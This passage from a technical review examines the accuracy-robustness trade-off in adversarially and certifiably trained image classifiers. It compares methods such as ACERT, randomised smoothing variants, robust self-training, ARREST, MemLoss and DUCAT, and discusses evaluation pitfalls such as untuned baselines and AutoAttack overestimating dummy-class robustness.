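Giving each method the same number of trials may also have affected the comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, the last 50 trials per seed enlarged SABR's hypervolume by 9% and MTL-IBP's by only 1%, so SABR would probably have gained more from a longer search. Limiting hours rather than trials would favour IBP, whose 300 trials at 2/255 took 96 hours, compared with 318 for CROWN-IBP.

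CROWN-IBP's large gain reflects more than tuning. The published 71.52% came from a different architecture, trained without some later improvements. CTBench also used a faster version of the method, which computes the loss directly and skips the bounds for each class. Kaulen and colleagues turned this shortcut off on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it.

The ranking of methods rests mainly on one architecture, the standard CNN7. In a preliminary experiment at 2/255 with narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions, the wide network did very well, but more than half of SABR's joint front over all architectures still came from the standard CNN7. Verification in that experiment was limited to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks because they are easier to verify.

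These problems do not account for the main result for older methods. IBP and CROWN-IBP improved because the search could raise κ, and low-compute verifiers lose little precision on such networks. The finding that SABR and MTL-IBP lead in different regions is less certain, since it depends partly on the limits of the search and on how accurately those verifiers measured the two methods' robustness.

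### ACERT and the choice of radius

An earlier paper on certified training, *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023), had already compared curves. It proposed ACERT, which gives each training image its own perturbation radius. For each image, ACERT finds the largest radius, up to a fixed limit, at which IBP can still prove the current network's answer correct, then trains on the IBP loss at that radius. An image that the network gets wrong even without a perturbation has radius zero and contributes only an ordinary loss. Finding the radii makes each training step take about 3.3 times as long as with the baseline, FastIBP, a version of IBP with a shorter training schedule.

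Nurlanov and colleagues measure robustness by the average certified radius over the test images, as a percentage of the limit. They combine it with clean accuracy in the accuracy-robustness trade-off (ART) score:

ART = √(clean accuracy × average certified radius)

At clean accuracy c and average radius r, adding one point of average radius raises the score as much as adding c/r points of clean accuracy. Changing the radius's units multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of methods.

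Varying κ in both methods gave a curve for each. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8.8/255, ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the limit and FastIBP's was 9%. But the advantage nearly vanishes in the region where both methods reach their highest ART scores:

| Method (CIFAR-10) | κ | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 0 | 48.94% | 41.23% | 44.91 |
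| FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 40.70% | 50.49 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 41.80% | 50.96 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 41.20% | 51.58 |

ACERT at its best κ scores 6.7 points higher than FastIBP at the usual κ of 0. Tuning κ in FastIBP closes 5.6 points of that gap, so comparing ACERT only with the untuned baseline would have made its gain look about six times as large. The tuning raises FastIBP's clean accuracy by almost 14 points and lowers its average radius by only half a point, which fits what Kaulen and colleagues later found for IBP. The tuned ACERT network still beats the tuned FastIBP network on both measures, by 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of average radius.

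The comparison also depends on which radius matters to the user. Suppose one network is provably right on 40% of images up to the full limit and on no others at any radius, while another is provably right on 80% of images up to half the limit and on none beyond it. Both have an average certified radius of 40% of the limit, but their certified accuracies at the full limit are 40% and 0%. At 75% clean accuracy, ACERT's average certified radius is about 1.6/255, twice FastIBP's 0.8/255, but this doesn't show that ACERT has higher certified accuracy at 8/255.

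### Matching clean accuracy in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing returns the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the network gives that answer with probability of at least p > 1/2, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The usual procedure estimates p from 100,000 noisy copies and accepts a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.

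The noise level σ is the trade-off parameter. An image with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a certified radius of 0.58. Doubling σ makes the image harder to recognise, so p falls. If p falls to 0.90, the radius grows to 0.64, but if it falls to 0.85, the radius shrinks to 0.52. More noise also causes more misclassifications, each of which counts as radius zero in the average.

Most papers on smoothing compared methods at equal σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* shows how this can reverse a ranking. The example concerns perturbations limited by the sum of their absolute changes, for which theory favours uniform noise over Gaussian noise:

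| Noise | σ | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.40% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.40% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.20% | 0.967 |

Gaussian noise seems more robust than uniform noise at equal σ, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower. When their clean accuracy is nearly the same, uniform noise gives more than twice the average radius.

The same study compares its own training method at seven levels of clean accuracy with plain Gaussian smoothing and with consistency regularisation, which trains the network to give similar predictions on different noisy copies. For perturbations limited by Euclidean length, the average certified radii at four of these levels are:

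| Clean accuracy, about | Gaussian | Consistency | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.492 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| 60% | 0.527 | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| 70% | 0.503 | 0.648 | 0.637 |
| 75% | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.556 |

The new method is far ahead of plain Gaussian smoothing at every level. Against consistency regularisation, its lead is about 0.01 at most, and it falls behind at 70%. The plain Gaussian curve also bends back below about 60% clean accuracy, where more noise lowers both measures.

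For perturbations limited by the sum of absolute changes, the new method beats consistency regularisation at all seven clean accuracy levels, scoring 0.783 against 0.734 at 60%. Most of that lead comes from certification rather than training. The new method combines certificates from Gaussian and uniform noise, while the baselines use only Gaussian noise. With Gaussian certificates alone, the new method's network scores 0.742 at 59.3% clean accuracy. A fair test of the training method would give the baselines the combined certificates too.

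## What has moved the whole curve outward?

A new method can push a trade-off curve outward only if better combinations of clean and robust accuracy are possible. In the example with alternating strips they aren't, because no classifier's clean and robust accuracy can sum to more than 1. Researchers disagree about whether a limit of this kind applies to photographs.

### Does a limit exist?

Tsipras and colleagues built a task in which the trade-off remains even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 95%, for example, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the weak features' average matches the label 99.9% of the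 time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can shift the means of all the weak features from ηy to −ηy. The sign of their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

To do better on clean inputs, a classifier has to rely on the weak features. But after the attack, a positive input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered negative input with a wrong one. A classifier that gets the attacked input right must get the unaltered one wrong. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common (95% to 5%), which leads to the limit that Tsipras and colleagues prove:

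robust accuracy ≤ 19 · (1 − clean accuracy)

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can't exceed 76%, and at 99% it can't exceed 19%. Choosing randomly between the two classifiers above would give about 17% robust accuracy at 99% clean accuracy, so the limit is nearly attainable.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether the classes in real image datasets are close enough together to force a trade-off. An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if no colour value differs by more than 2ε between them. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest such distance between images of different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

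| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | 2ε at the usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

All the distances between classes are greater than 2ε, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class.

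This classifier needs to know every possible member of each class, whereas a network learns from a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, not the distributions behind them. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would also pass the test, because with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker can bridge a distance of only 0.12. The measurements therefore show that photographs are unlike the alternating strips, where the classes touch, but they don't rule out a trade-off caused by many weak features.

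*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a third account, in which the trade-off comes from having too little data. The argument uses linear regression. For example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 0. Many weights fit this example, and the method picks the smallest, which are all zero. After adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0), with y = 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0).

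The weight on x₁ has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on x₂ has moved away from its true value of 0. If x₂ varies much more than x₁, the second change adds more error than the first removes. With zero means and variances of 1 for x₁ and 7 for x₂, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2, even though the new example is correct. A third example, (0, 1, 0) with y = 0, would be enough to recover the true rule and remove the error. In adversarial training, the perturbed images are like the new example, which is correct but can increase the error, and more data should reduce the harm they do.

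On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. A concurrent analysis that Raghunathan and colleagues discuss can reconcile the two findings. In that analysis, the loss of clean accuracy for small perturbations first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

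Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest a shortage of data or of methods that use it well. PGD adversarial training and TRADES did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved both its clean and robust accuracy.

None of these results shows how high the curve for photographs could go. A measured trade-off curve depends on the method, dataset, network size and training budget, and changing any of them can move it.

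### More data

Robust self-training adds unlabelled images to adversarial training. It trains a standard network on the labelled images, uses that network to label the others, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this gives robustness without increasing clean error.

They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at a radius of 8/255:

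| Training method | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

Both robust methods improved on both measures. There is no sweep over β, but if both TRADES curves fall as clean accuracy rises, the one with unlabelled images is at least 7.7 points higher everywhere between 84.0% and 89.7% clean accuracy. The extra images reduce the trade-off without eliminating it. PGD adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points compared with standard training on the same images, down from 7.9 points without the extra images.

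A weak baseline probably inflates the 12.7-point gain in robust accuracy for PGD adversarial training. Compared with the early-stopped WideResNet-34-10 in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained without extra data, self-training gains 5.4 points of clean accuracy and only 1.9 points of robust accuracy. This is still an outward move, but mostly in clean accuracy.

How a method uses the extra images also matters. Robust consistency training uses the same unlabelled images but only penalises changes in the prediction under attack, without assigning labels. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, 0.8 points lower than TRADES without extra images, and its robust accuracy was 56.5%, 1.1 points higher. This could be a move along the TRADES curve.

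For some perturbations, there was no trade-off to begin with. Raghunathan and colleagues trained another network on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy to 75.1% and clean accuracy to 95.8%.

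Generated images can have a similar effect to real ones. In the SOVR study, the recipe with a million generated images raised the AutoAttack accuracy of both PGD adversarial training and TRADES by more than 7 points, and their clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. That recipe also used a slightly shallower network, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement. The gain in robust accuracy is several times the difference among PGD adversarial training, TRADES and SOVR within either recipe.

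Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, likewise credit extra data and generative models with the most impressive recent progress. They estimate that the best robust accuracy from other techniques had risen by only about one percentage point a year since 2018. They also note that training with extra data takes more computation and breaks the usual rule that compared methods should have the same data.

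### Larger networks

A larger network can also move the operating point outward with the same loss function. In the SOVR study, PGD adversarial training scored about 4 points higher on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10 than with a PreActResNet-18.

*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi et al., 2023) found a similar difference with its method, ARREST. Going from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 86.63% to 90.24% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.14% to 50.20%. With standard training, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 94.53% to 95.37%. The larger network therefore reduced the clean accuracy that ARREST gives up relative to standard training, from 7.9 points to 5.1.

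### Three methods with published curves

Most new methods are published with only one operating point, but three come with a sweep that includes TRADES at several values of β: ARREST, vanilla feature distillation and *MemLoss*. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed vanilla feature distillation, described in *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training*, as an addition to existing methods. *MemLoss* reuses perturbed images from the previous epoch.

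| Method | Settings swept | β in the TRADES sweep | Strongest tests in the main results | Extra resources in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distillation | β from 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | PGD-20 and C&W | A frozen standard network |
| ARREST | Three drift thresholds | 0.5, 1 and 6 | AutoAttack | A frozen standard network |
| MemLoss | β from 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 4 | AutoAttack | Stored perturbed images |

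**Feature distillation** tries to keep the predictive but fragile features that adversarial training tends to discard. Cao and colleagues first train a standard network on clean images and freeze it. They then train a robust network of the same architecture with the loss

CE + β · (robustness term) + λ · [ ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖ + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ ]

Here h and h₀ are the internal features of the robust network and the frozen standard network, x is the clean image, and x′ is the perturbed one. The last term pulls the robust network's features for both images towards the standard network's features for the clean image.

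At equal β, adding distillation to TRADES clearly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left robust accuracy similar. In the main comparison on a ResNet-18, distillation raised clean accuracy from 81.1% to 87.5% and accuracy under PGD from 53.5% to 54.7%. Raising the weight λ increased clean accuracy and lowered robustness, so λ is a second trade-off parameter.

Cao and colleagues left the baselines at their default settings, but they included rival methods that also learn from another network. The best of these when combined with TRADES was LBGAT, with 83.1% clean and 54.1% robust accuracy. An additional network alone therefore doesn't account for the whole gain.

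The larger weakness is the lack of AutoAttack results. In the same experiments, adversarial logit pairing, an older method, had 51.8% accuracy under PGD but only 29.7% under C&W, so PGD can badly overstate robustness here. TRADES with distillation showed no such drop, with 55.5% under C&W. This is encouraging, but both attacks rely on gradients, and a method that deliberately retains fragile features should be tested against a wider variety of attacks.

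**ARREST** starts adversarial training from a standard network instead of random parameters. Suzuki and colleagues train the network on clean images for 100 epochs, then run PGD adversarial training for 20 more. During those 20 epochs, an extra loss term keeps the network's features for a perturbed image close to the features that a frozen copy of the original network produces for the clean image. In the first ten of them, if the network's features for a clean image have drifted past a threshold from the frozen copy's, ARREST replaces the PGD perturbation with random noise of the same maximum size.

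Raising ARREST's threshold increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues tried three thresholds and plotted the results alongside those of TRADES at β = 0.5, 1 and 6. At similar AutoAttack accuracy, ARREST had higher clean accuracy than TRADES.

The published numbers support this conclusion. ARREST at its lowest threshold had 90.24% clean accuracy and 50.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network at β = 1, which has the same architecture, was 1.6 points lower on clean accuracy and 1.1 points lower on robust accuracy, even though it was tested only against PGD-20, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

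How ARREST compares with well-tuned baselines is less clear. The ARREST paper's results for TRADES at β = 6 come from the public 2019 model, and the original TRADES code used a lower weight decay than ARREST does, which can lower robust accuracy by several points. The paper's PGD baseline has only 44.04% AutoAttack accuracy. ARREST has 3.9 points more clean accuracy than the early-stopped PGD network in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* but 1.7 points less AutoAttack accuracy, so neither is better on both measures.

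Suzuki and colleagues introduced the accuracy robustness distance (ARDist) to rank methods by one number. They fit a cubic curve to the clean and AutoAttack accuracies of 22 published CIFAR-10 models and ARREST, then measured how far each model is from the curve. Models above the curve get a positive score. ARREST scores 3.52, ahead of LBGAT at 2.71.

The curve is fitted across models from different methods, and its slope affects the ranking. LBGAT has 88.22% clean accuracy and 52.18% AutoAttack accuracy. ARREST's clean accuracy is 2.0 points higher and its robust accuracy is 2.0 points lower. Between these two clean accuracies, the fitted curve falls by almost 4 robust points per clean point, partly because several older models with high clean accuracy have very low robust accuracy. ARREST therefore scores higher than LBGAT, although LBGAT might be able to make the same trade-off at another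 setting. Determining which method has the better curve would require testing LBGAT across a range of settings.

ARREST's advantage doesn't seem to come from more computing time. Each epoch with ten-step PGD takes roughly 11 or 12 times as much computation as a standard epoch. By that count, ARREST's 120 epochs take less than half as much computation as the 76 epochs of the original TRADES recipe. ARREST and feature distillation also need only one network at test time, unlike the methods that mix the outputs of two networks.

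**MemLoss** needs no second network. For each training image x it stores the perturbed version x″ from the previous epoch and adds one term to the TRADES loss:

β′ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x″)) · (1 − probability of the true class on x″)

The last factor gives more weight to old perturbations that still fool the network. The aim is to keep the network resistant to earlier perturbations as it adapts to new ones.

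The sweep in which MemLoss stayed ahead of TRADES kept β′ at 2 and varied only β. Separate AutoAttack results on a ResNet-18 allow a comparison at matched robust accuracy:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 5 | 82.85% | 48.84% |
| MemLoss, β = 3 | 84.52% | 48.87% |
| MemLoss, β = 5 | 83.08% | 49.79% |

MemLoss has 1.7 points more clean accuracy than TRADES at almost the same robust accuracy. All methods used the same network and a weight decay of 0.0005, which makes the baseline stronger than the original 2019 recipe. The study chose checkpoints by accuracy on the test images, which inflates the results of both methods, and it does not report how much results vary between runs. An outward move of this size is plausible, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

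The result also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, MemLoss gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 points of robust accuracy over TRADES. On SVHN, it gained 1.9 points of robust accuracy but lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy, so it did not dominate TRADES on that dataset.

MemLoss requires modest additional compute and storage. It doesn't regenerate the old perturbations, but it does run the network on them and store one extra copy of the training set.

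### Dummy classes and a measurement error

The largest apparent outward move without extra data came from DUCAT, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that adversarial training is too strict because it requires a network to put a clean image and its perturbed version in the same class. DUCAT adds a matching dummy class for each real class, which can hold perturbed images that are hard to classify. At test time, it converts any dummy-class prediction to the corresponding real class.

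Wang and colleagues added DUCAT to four existing methods and tested each on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy. Cons-AT is adversarial training that also encourages similar predictions on differently altered copies of an image.

| Base method | Without DUCAT | With DUCAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 88.81% / 58.61% |
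| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 89.51% / 57.18% |
| MART | 77.93% / 46.70% | 80.65% / 50.18% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 77.74% / 48.17% |

DUCAT seemed to add 5.9 points of clean accuracy and 11.9 points of robust accuracy to PGD adversarial training. If this were correct, a small change to the output layer would have raised robust accuracy more than a million synthetic images did in the SOVR study. The evaluation looked sound, since it used AutoAttack and averaged three runs.

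Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of classifiers with dummy classes. AutoAttack assumes an ordinary classifier, and its definition of a successful attack doesn't match how these classifiers reach their final answer. With an evaluation designed for them, the measured robust accuracy of PGD adversarial training with DUCAT on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. In another set of results for the same method, robust accuracy fell from 56.80% under AutoAttack to 35.60% or 26.42%, depending on the version of the new test.

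After the correction, the DUCAT network has 88.81% clean and 29.52% robust accuracy, so it no longer dominates PGD adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 17.2 points lower. It may even be behind the 2019 TRADES curve, where the ResNet-18 at β = 0.2 was 0.8 points higher on clean accuracy and 8.2 points higher on robust accuracy, although the TRADES robust accuracy was measured only under PGD-20.

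There were earlier reasons to doubt DUCAT's robustness gains. It barely improved the robustness of TRADES on CIFAR-10, or of PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues had also tried a stricter version that always assigned perturbed training images to the dummy classes, which did extremely well under PGD-10 but collapsed under AutoAttack. They took this as a reason to soften the training labels, but the result also showed that dummy classes could produce robustness to some attacks and not others.

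### A better method, more resources or an error?

The curve can appear to move outward because of a better method, more resources or a measurement error, and each explanation needs a different check.

Researchers can test whether a gain comes from extra resources by giving the old method the same data, network and computing time. Suzuki and colleagues did this for data by training both robust self-training and ARREST with the same additional unlabelled images. Robust self-training reached 91.62% clean and 54.81% AutoAttack accuracy, while ARREST reached 93.17% and 55.73%. ARREST was still ahead on both measures, so its lead can't be due to the extra images. If the gap had closed, the original gain would have come from the data, but it would still be useful to anyone with the data and computing time.

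To check for measurement error, researchers need an evaluation that targets the system's final answer, after any step that converts or combines the network's outputs. Using the same standard attack for every method isn't enough if that attack is poorly suited to one of them. Only a stronger test revealed the error in DUCAT's results. A check on resources would have found nothing wrong, because DUCAT and its baselines had the same data and nearly identical networks. A better attack can't overturn a certified accuracy result, because a valid proof already covers every permitted perturbation.

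A lead that remains after both checks is evidence for a better method if the baseline has had the same tuning and the lead holds at matched clean accuracy. By this standard, MemLoss has a small lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 that still needs to be confirmed with repeated runs. There is good evidence that ARREST improves on the 2019 TRADES models, but not that it improves on LBGAT. Feature distillation has the largest reported gain in clean accuracy of the three, but its robustness has been tested least rigorously.
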